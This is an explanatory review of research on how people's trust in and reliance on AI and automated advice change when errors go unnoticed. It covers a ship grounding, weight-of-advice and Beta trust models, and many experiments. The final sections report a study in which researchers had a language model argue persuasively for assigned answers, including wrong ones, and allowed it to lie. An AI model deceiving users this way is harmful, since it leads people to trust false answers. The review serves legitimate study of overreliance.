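# How people's trust in AI advice changes over repeated use when its errors are hidden

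## Trust, reliance and errors that users cannot see

Research on trust in automation studies how people decide when to follow a machine and when to rely on their own judgement. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on the subject to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for adjusting users' reliance on decision aids. The aids of that period mostly followed fixed rules, while today's AI advisers answer open questions about investments, diagnoses and job applicants. People who use either kind repeatedly can learn how far to follow it only by finding out when it was wrong. Often they find out late or never, or the wrong answer looks right. A shipping accident in 1995 is a well-documented example because investigators reconstructed the error almost minute by minute.

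### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At about 22:25 the next day it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

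NTSB investigators found that about 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver separated enough for the receiver to lose the satellites. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading, with no correction for wind or current. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on showed the letters SOL and DR on a display about three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read the mark and kept steering by the false position. The receiver had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had wired one to it.

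As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, so both positions were calculated from speed and heading, and they matched while the ship drifted west-southwest.

The officers followed the wrong position for more than 33 hours. The three who stood watch in turn during the last afternoon and evening all plotted their hourly fixes from the GPS. The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio system based on land stations, which gave the ship's correct position after the grounding. The second officer testified that he did not usually compare the two systems. The chief officer recalled comparing them at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered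 a few hours later.

Most of what the officers took as confirmation of the GPS position depended on that same position. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target about 7 miles away and concluded it was the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because the GPS showed the ship on its track and the target appeared when and where he expected the buoy. He could not see it because of glare on the water. A different buoy, Asia Rip, lay about 17 miles west of the intended track, roughly where the ship actually was. He told the master that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar, but not that he had never seen it. The next buoy, BB, did not appear at all. The second officer told the master he had seen it because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

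The officers on the bridge also had evidence that the position was wrong. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and took no action. NTSB investigators listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first in their statement of probable cause, but they also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The case therefore does not show that trust alone put the ship aground, but it does show how a wrong position can give a crew reasons to keep believing it.

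### Trust and reliance can part

Trust is a person's stated or felt belief that an adviser is accurate and dependable. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, measured by how often they switch to the adviser's answer or how far they move towards it. In everyday speech, people use "trust" for both, and some researchers do too. Wong and colleagues mention a compilation of over 300 definitions of trust, and they include reliance behaviour among the meanings researchers have given the word.

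Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, separated trust from reliance in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes the procedure in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report. Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then looked at investment options, with real money to win or lose, and provisionally decided how much to invest. Finally, they received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could change the amount.

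In all three experiments, people took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's, despite their stated preference. One experiment measured trust separately. Participants who trusted AI less chose a human adviser more readily, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. The psychologists suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice. An earlier poster from the project, Musso and Kappes (2023), covers two experiments in which 138 and 578 people made repeated choices over 32 and 26 rounds of an investment game. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were good, so their result concerns how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much.

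*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a similar split in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than those of a financial professional, but a majority picked the professional when they could choose their adviser.

People can also trust an AI adviser more without following its advice more. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. Donations did not differ between the groups. This is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and behaviour than it seems, because the human advisers did not shift donations either,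 and people's minds about giving may simply be hard to change.

Trust is still relevant to reliance. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the research, reports that people use advice more when they think the adviser is expert, whether the adviser is a human or an AI. The City St George's result also has at least one small counterexample. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics with 384 participants, Roberts found that people gave more weight to investment advice labelled as human, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned. The safest reading is that people's general opinion of AI is a poor predictor of how they will use a particular recommendation, so surveys of trust cannot replace measurements of reliance.

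### How experimenters measure reliance

Musso and Kappes used the judge-adviser design, in which a person answers a question, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter records the first answer and compares it with the final one to see what the advice changed.

Researchers usually compute one of two measures. Where the answers are categories, such as fund A or fund B, they take only the cases in which the adviser disagrees with the person's first answer and count the share in which the person switches. Where the answers are quantities, they use the weight of advice:

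weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an investor first puts £200 into a fund, the adviser recommends £600, and the investor settles on £300. The weight of advice is (300 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 0.25, so the investor has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the investor adopted it. When the advice equals the first answer, the formula divides by zero, so experimenters have to drop the case.

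Neither measure requires anyone to know the right answer. That makes both easy to use, but it also means that 0.25 might be too much or far too little. To tell which, one needs the idea of calibration: the match between how much a person relies on an adviser and how accurate the adviser is. For quantities the right match follows from a short calculation. Let the person's errors and the adviser's errors be independent and average out to zero, with standard deviations p and a. If the person gives the advice weight w, the variance of the final error is (1 − w)²p² + w²a², which is smallest when

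w = p² / (p² + a²)

An adviser exactly as accurate as the person should get a weight of one half, and one whose typical error is half the person's should get 0.8. Over-reliance means giving an adviser more weight than its accuracy warrants or, in a single case, following advice that is wrong. Outside a laboratory, the adviser's typical error, a, is hard to estimate because people can do so only by comparing advice with the truth. If they miss some of the errors, their estimate will be too low.

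Wong and colleagues draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's actual trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and perceived trustworthiness on the vertical axis. Points above the line represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust. The vertical axis combines users' belief with their reliance, but the experiments above suggest that the two need separate axes.

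### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they use an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which names two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or recommendation that is wrong. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

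The Royal Majesty's officers made errors of both commission and omission. Their error of commission was plotting the ship's course from a false position. Their error of omission concerned the depth of water. The ship's depth alarm normally went off with less than 3 metres under the keel, but that night it was set to zero, a setting for use in port. During the last hour, the ship crossed shoals shallow enough in places to trigger the alarm at its normal setting. No officer recalled an alarm, but with the alarm set to zero, its silence did not mean that the water was deep.

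Omission errors are harder to study with the judge-adviser design, which measures how far a person moves towards a piece of advice. When a system flags nothing, there is no such movement to measure. Omission errors also become more likely as people stop looking for themselves. STN Atlas, the maker of the ship's navigation system, had raised this risk in its manual, which warned that an officer overseeing a faultless system might lose interest in the task.

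### How an error stays hidden

A hidden error is a wrong output that the user does not recognise as wrong when using it. Whether an error is hidden depends on the user as well as the output, since a specialist may notice a mistake that others miss. An error can also be partly visible. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to select job applicants with the help of algorithmic scores, which were biased for some participants. About 60% of the participants given biased scores did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. As a group, however, participants given biased scores corrected more scores than those given unbiased ones. Some evidently saw that individual scores were wrong without seeing the pattern behind them.

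Errors stay hidden in three main ways. The simplest is that users learn the truth late or never. The Royal Majesty's officers got all their feedback at once, after 33 hours. An employer who rejects an applicant on an algorithm's recommendation will usually never learn how well that applicant would have done the job, and so can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

Even when the correct answer is available, users sometimes lack the knowledge to recognise an error. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, correct choices rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, they fell by almost 30. Participants earned more if they chose well, so they had a reason to check. But the better overall deal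 was not immediately obvious, even though one provider was always cheaper at any given level of contributions, according to the University of Bayreuth's (2026) announcement of the study. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

Finally, users may see an outcome promptly and still learn little about the advice, because outcomes have many causes. Good investment advice can lose money in a falling market, and bad advice can make money in a rising one. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* found that participants' preference for following the AI weakened when they saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the outcomes distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. If an adviser picks the better of two investments 60% of the time, it takes about 100 independent results for that record to be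 two standard errors above chance, and few private investors will ever collect that many.

A system's error rate can therefore vary independently of how visible its errors are. The table shows four imaginary systems that each produce 1,000 outputs.

| | User notices 90% of errors | User notices 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **System errs in 1% of outputs** | 10 errors, 9 noticed | 10 errors, 1 noticed |
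| **System errs in 10% of outputs** | 100 errors, 90 noticed | 100 errors, 10 noticed |

A user who judges systems only by the errors they notice will rate the top-left system (9 noticed) and the bottom-right system (10 noticed) about equally, although the bottom-right system is wrong ten times as often.

A device whose errors are usually obvious can also fail in a way that its users miss. The Royal Majesty's officers had seen their GPS fail before, when a poor signal made the map on the radar screen jump about, which they called "chopping". Those failures were hard to miss because they usually also set off the autopilot's alarm. The officers had a routine of changing the steering mode, then acknowledging the alarm and waiting a few minutes for the signal to return. When the GPS failed on the voyage from Bermuda, the map did not jump and the alarm did not sound. The GPS gave the same chirps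 and displayed the same letters, SOL and DR, as it did during chopping, but all the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters.

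## How trust moves when errors are visible

The Royal Majesty's officers had learned to handle the GPS failures they could see. Psychologists have studied people's reactions to visible faults since the early 1990s. Their results give a baseline for judging what changes when errors are hidden.

### Faults in a simulated plant

In *Trust in Automation* (1996), Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray tested Muir's 1987 model on people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand, and the screen showed them how it was performing. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust spread from one function of the pump to another, but not to other equipment in the plant. Operators used automation they trusted and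 switched to manual control when they distrusted it.

In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (1992), John Lee and Moray tracked trust from trial to trial in a similar plant. When the pump developed a fault, trust fell and took several trials to recover. In their statistical model, trust depended on its own previous level, the plant's performance, and faults in both the current and previous trials, so a fault continued to reduce trust after it had passed.

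In another study, in 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. This is one reason people can keep relying on automation after their trust in it falls. An operator who has lost some trust in the pump's automatic control will tend to leave it on if they trust their manual control even less.

### The Beta model of trust

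Yaohui Guo and X. Jessie Yang described the same pattern with a simple formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021). Their model keeps two running totals for each user, a for good experiences and b for bad ones:

trust = a / (a + b)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a probability curve over values between 0 and 1 whose average is a / (a + b). The starting values of a and b represent what the user believes before the first use. Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed, usually larger, weight to b. Guo and Yang estimated the weights separately for each person.

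Suppose a user starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so trust is 8/10, or 0.80, and that each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. One success raises trust to 9/11, or 0.82. One failure lowers it to 8/13, or 0.62, and the user then needs twelve successes in a row to get back to 0.80. The fall is so much larger than the rise partly because a failure counts three times as much as a success, and partly because trust that is already high has further to fall than to rise. A failure lowers trust less when the user has more experience. If the user had started with a = 80 and b = 20, the same failure would have lowered trust only from 0.80 to 0.78.

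Suppose the user with a = 8 and b = 2 receives ten answers, eight right and two wrong. How the user's trust changes depends on what they learn about those answers.

| What the user registers | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten outcomes as they were | 8 + 8 = 16 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Ten successes, because the two errors looked right | 8 + 10 = 18 | 2 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

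In both the second and third rows, the user never discovers the errors. The rows differ in whether the user counts an answer that merely looks right as a success. If so, hidden errors raise trust; otherwise, they leave it unchanged. The formula is compatible with either assumption, so choosing between 0.90 and 0.80 requires experiments.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model fit some people better than others. Besides people who updated their trust much as the model assumes, Guo and Yang identified "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low.

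In this model, users can misjudge an adviser's accuracy even when they see every error. With the weights used here, 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, trust in an adviser that is right 80% of the time eventually settles at about 0.57, because 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.57. The more heavily users weigh failures relative to successes, the more they underrate a good adviser.

### When the error comes, and how bad it is

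In the Beta model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust, because only the totals count, and every failure has the same weight. People seem to weigh outcomes less evenly.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI classifier's verdicts. Participants imagined they were looking for security threats in a military setting or for images harmful to children on social media. Most saw one error, always a false alarm, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no error. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

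Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. In the military setting, a severe error in last place lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error, while a mild error there did not measurably lower it. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgive less when the stakes are high, because only the military setting showed significant differences. The data support this weakly, since the overall analysis found no significant effect involving the setting. The corresponding drop in the social media setting was 0.55 points, which is not negligible, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. As for timing, participants gave their only rating straight after the last image, so trust had no time to recover after a late error.

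Repeated ratings show recovery more clearly. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Patricia Kahr and colleagues had 208 people judge 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing AI advice. The advice contained an error either early or late in the sequence. Trust fell after either error and soon recovered. Reliance fell only after the early error, and it recovered too. The Beta model would predict a weaker reaction to late errors, because by then the user has a longer record to weigh against them.

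*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) covered a longer period, with three sessions over several days. Its 201 participants had to find the one house out of 12 that met all of a client's requirements, and could ask an automated system for a suggestion. In each session, the system was either always right or always wrong. Participants could check a suggestion by opening the house's details, and many evidently did. Of those who asked for a suggestion, 62% submitted it when the system was right and 15% when it was wrong.

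Trust rose and fell with the AI's accuracy. It dropped significantly whenever a wrong session came after a right one. When the first session was wrong and the next two were right, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Among participants who got three wrong sessions, the share who asked for help fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. Users who stop asking can miss later improvements in the advice.

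The study also offers some evidence that first impressions affect trust. Participants whose only good session came first trusted the system more, on average, than those whose only good session came last. But Tolmeijer and colleagues averaged trust over all three sessions, which favours a good start even if order has no lasting effect. In the Beta model with the starting values and weights above, and two tasks per session, both kinds of user would finish with trust of 0.42, but their averages would be 0.60 for the good start and 0.43 for the good finish. In the study, when the system was right in two of the three sessions, the order made no significant difference.

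The stakes of a decision may affect how fast trust changes as well as how much. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 245 people predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases advised them, and they learned after each case whether their answer was correct. Some participants lost 5 points for a wrong answer and others lost 20. Li and colleagues inferred trust, as one of three hidden levels, from the pattern of accepted and rejected advice rather than asking about it. These levels were more stable when the penalty was larger. This seems to conflict with the idea that high stakes make trust fragile, although a level inferred from choices may not measure the same thing as a questionnaire rating.

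### Algorithm aversion

Some people who see an algorithm make mistakes stop using it, even though it is still better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of their five studies, participants predicted how well MBA students would do from information in their applications, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

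Later work supports the effect but limits it to narrower conditions. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Benedikt Berger and colleagues found no difference in how far people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared only once people had become familiar with an adviser and seen it err, and it disappeared when the adviser visibly learned from experience. Such improvement may also explain why trust kept rising in the housing experiment when the system had started badly and then improved. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that participants, who mostly had no record of the adviser's errors, gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to the same advice labelled as human. The name "algorithm aversion" is therefore misleading if it suggests a general dislike of algorithms.

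How people respond to a model's errors also depends on the choices they have. The 2015 studies asked participants to commit to one forecaster or the other. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants adjust the model's forecasts, and people became much more willing to use an imperfect model, even when they could change its forecasts only slightly. Most users of AI advice can likewise take part of it, or take it in one case and ignore it in the next.

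### Seeing outcomes and reading explanations

When people can weigh advice case by case, seeing whether it was right can make them rely on it more. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, in which participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first predicted alone, then saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. Some learned the real outcome after each case. Some saw a chart showing which factors drove the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

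In both experiments, participants gave the AI's advice more weight when they received outcome feedback. Explanations had a smaller, unreliable effect, and combining them with feedback brought no extra benefit. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more was mostly the right response. With a poor AI, feedback should have lowered reliance, and neither experiment suggests that feedback raises trust in bad advisers.

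An exploratory analysis of successive cases found both growing trust and something like algorithm aversion among people who received feedback. Their reliance on the AI tended to rise from one case to the next. But after they moved towards a prediction that turned out to be further from the truth than their own first answer, they relied on the AI less in the next case, and their error there was larger. Among people without feedback, reliance neither grew significantly nor fell after harmful advice. This looks more like the 0.80 user than the 0.90 user, though ten cases are too few to rule out a slow rise.

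Feedback had less effect on the accuracy of predictions. The AI's advice reduced participants' average error by 15% to 17% without feedback and by 19% to 22% with it, and the extra gain from feedback was significant in only one of the two experiments. In every group, participants did worse after seeing the advice in 21% to 24% of cases. Participants evidently learned from feedback that the AI was good on the whole, but not how to recognise the cases in which it was wrong.

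Kahr and colleagues found a similar result with a sentencing task in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023). People estimated the jail terms in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate AI more and relied on it more. Over the 20 cases, their trust in it grew and their reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations helped only when the AI was accurate. Participants must have had some way to tell good advice from bad for their trust to differ like this, so the result is weak evidence about users who have none.

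### Learning and inertia

Averages over many people can look like smooth learning even when individuals usually leave their estimates unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for ten cases each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their rating did not change.

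Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with a version of the Beta formula that gives successes and failures equal weight. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as the formula required (a slope of 0.494). For the reports that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount. The average mixes many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed a good deal. Selecting the reports that changed pushes the slope up, so the higher figure does not show that people update almost perfectly once they update at all.

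Participants were more likely to change their reported belief about the AI's accuracy when an outcome was further from what they had expected. But surprise does not explain why some participants never changed their reports over the 30 cases, because the outcomes they saw were, on average, just as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs started and ended about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy. Participants who changed their reports at least once reduced the gap from about 31 points to 21.

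A trust rating can stay the same for several reasons. Some people may have learned nothing, while others may have changed their minds too little to move the slider, or rounded to the nearest ten. A person can also learn from every case and end with the same rating. Suppose the user in the worked example gave successes and failures equal weight. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, trust would be 16/20, or 0.80, the same as before. Those outcomes would support the user's original estimate, whereas trust would have fallen if the adviser had been right only five times out of ten. A user who ignored the outcomes would have stayed at 0.80 in either case. To tell these two users apart, an experimenter has to vary the adviser's accuracy and check whether trust changes with it.

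### Following a robot that has already failed

People sometimes keep following a machine after seeing it fail, even into visible danger. 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* ("At a robot's word, three in five turned away from the exit and into the fire"), a Korean news report, describes a virtual-reality experiment at the University of California, Merced. About 300 students followed a guide robot through a replica of a real laboratory. The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistake each time. Then a fire or a shooting broke out, and the robot told the student to follow it. In all, 59% of participants walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that did not look human.

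The students seem to have taken the emergency seriously, since they all escaped or hid immediately when the robot lost power and stopped guiding them. Virtual reality is also a reasonable substitute for a real building in this kind of test. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared a robot-led evacuation in a real building with one in a virtual copy, and found that people chose similar exits, took about as long and trusted the robot about as much in both.

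More than 59% of the students might have followed the robot if it had made no mistakes, so that figure does not show that the mistakes had no effect. A small earlier experiment at Georgia Tech allows that comparison. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a room, then filled a corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it navigate badly.

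In other settings, visible errors do make people wary of robots. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. An emergency is different because there is little time to think. The Merced researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to stay close to others, including a robot that seems well-meaning. If so, the students may have known that the robot was unreliable and followed it anyway. Their behaviour is a reason not to assume that a visible error will change what people do, but it is weaker evidence about an analyst or a doctor who has time to compare an AI's advice with its record.

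## What happens when nobody tells users the AI was wrong

In Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, the AI was better than its users on average, so they could not show how people respond to a bad adviser when nobody points out its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied both an assistant's accuracy and whether its users learned the right answers.

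### Five conversations with an assistant

The four experiments drew on 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. Many have an intuitive answer that is wrong. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. The level falls, but only 19% of a test group answered correctly.

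Participants first answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. In the first experiment they got 49% right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, except in the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they would talk to an adviser who might not always be correct.

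The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. A helpful assistant argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. The participant had answered all four questions with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. Each assistant argued for the participant's answer in two conversations and against it in the other two, so agreement could not help participants tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one. In earlier studies, agreement had helped people judge advisers without feedback.

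In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's first answer. Jones and colleagues measured reliance as the share of participants who switched. In Experiments 1 and 2, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had little confidence, and the assistant was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record. In Experiment 3, they chose the question the participant had been most confident about among those answered correctly, so the assistant was always wrong.

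The choice of question affects how much switching to expect by chance. Someone who is completely unsure will pick the other answer half the time when asked again, while someone who is certain never will. Jones and colleagues therefore used the formula

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

with confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Average confidence in the final question was 0.21 in Experiment 1, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. It was 0.95 in Experiment 3, which gives about 3%. If 40% of participants switched, that would be no more than chance in Experiment 1, but strong evidence of persuasion in Experiment 3.

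### Switching with and without feedback

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Participants saw right answers | Chance rate | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | about 40% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 3% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
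| 3 | AI | No | 3% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | about 5% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Human | Yes | about 5% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation, and they evidently learned from it. At the end, 95% followed an assistant that had always been right, while 61%, still well above chance, followed one that had always been wrong. When a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because users can choose the other option. Participants who had fully learned this would have kept their own answer.

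Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the right answers. The assistant's record made no difference, and about nine in ten participants switched in every group. On its own, this result is limited because nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a good record to increase switching. Jones and colleagues also ran the two experiments at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways.

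Jones and colleagues addressed both problems in Experiment 3. They randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not, and the final question was one on which students were hard to persuade. Among students who saw the right answers, 67% switched their answer for the helpful assistant and 21% for the unhelpful one. Among those who didn't, 38% switched for the helpful assistant and 48% for the unhelpful one.

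The ten-point gap in favour of the unhelpful assistant could easily be chance. With roughly 50 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 30 points in favour of the unhelpful assistant to about 10 points in favour of the helpful one. Participants without feedback may therefore have learned a little about the assistant, but far too little to produce the 46-point difference found among those with feedback.

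Feedback also had a drawback in this experiment. Participants who had learned from it to rely on a helpful assistant were more likely to be misled by the assistant's first mistake, its final answer, which was always wrong. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been very confident in, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally good assistant without feedback.

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint that gave the AI's answer. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but the assistant's record had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% switched after a helpful record and 6% after an unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Participants who received feedback may therefore have been learning how reliable the AI's answers were, rather than building a relationship with it through conversation.

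### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all saw the right answers. Their advisers had either a helpful or a mixed record. The final question was one the participant had answered with relatively high confidence, and that answer was wrong as often as right.

Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's first answer, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, participants ended up with the AI's answer 90% of the time if its record was helpful and 55% if it was not. For human advisers, the difference was not significant (51% against 45%).

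The human advisers were other participants, with no special knowledge of the questions. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Participants may have doubted a human adviser's reasoning even after seeing that the adviser was right. The result does not show that people would rely on an AI more than on a doctor or an accountant. It also does not show whether people keep following human advisers whose errors stay hidden, because everyone received feedback.

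### Reliance that starts high

In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. In Experiment 1, where participants saw the right answers, the rate fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations with a mixed assistant, and from 56% to 35% with an unhelpful one. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it. The researchers had expected participants to be wary at first and to rely on the assistant more as it proved reliable.

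The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. In most of the first conversations of Experiment 4, the AI argued for the right answer, which is easier to defend. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which it was right about half the time, a helpful record raised switching from 74% to 90%. In Experiment 3, people who saw confirmation of a helpful assistant's record switched much more often than people who did not. Reliance can therefore grow when users see that an assistant is right, as it did in the speed-dating experiments. In the conversations without feedback, reliance on an assistant that kept being wrong did not fall.

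In Experiment 2, switching showed no clear trend over the first four conversations, whatever the assistant's record. The one exception in Experiment 3 was among participants who talked to a helpful assistant without feedback, whose switching rose from 65% in the first conversation to 100% in the fourth. The rise may have been chance, because the 100% figure comes from only 18 conversations and switching fell to 38% on the harder final question. If the rise was real, it came from the assistant's right answers, because switching did not rise with the unhelpful assistant.

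Under the Beta model, hidden errors could either raise trust or leave it unchanged, and these results suggest they leave it unchanged. Leaving errors uncorrected did not make participants rely more on the assistant, but they relied on it so heavily from the start that this did little to protect them from its mistakes.

### Errors that users resist but do not hold against the AI

Many participants without feedback resisted wrong answers at first. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, the assistant persuaded 88% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. By the final conversation, however, those with an unhelpful assistant followed it as readily as other participants followed a helpful one.

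Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. That caution was partly justified, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. When people disagree with an assistant and nobody tells them the correct answer, they cannot tell from the disagreement alone who made the mistake.

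Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that right answers were more persuasive than wrong ones by about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their first answer, and by about 17 points when they were 90% confident. The advantage was larger at high confidence mainly because people who were confident and correct were hard to talk out of their answers. In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for a right answer and 33% when they argued for a wrong one. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

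The advantage of right answers over wrong ones also depended on conversation. In Experiment 3, among participants without feedback, wrong hints in the first four rounds were about as persuasive as right ones (32% for wrong, 25% for right), while in conversation right answers were clearly more persuasive (48% for wrong, 81% for right). A wrong position is harder to defend when someone asks questions about it. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and the AI gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5.

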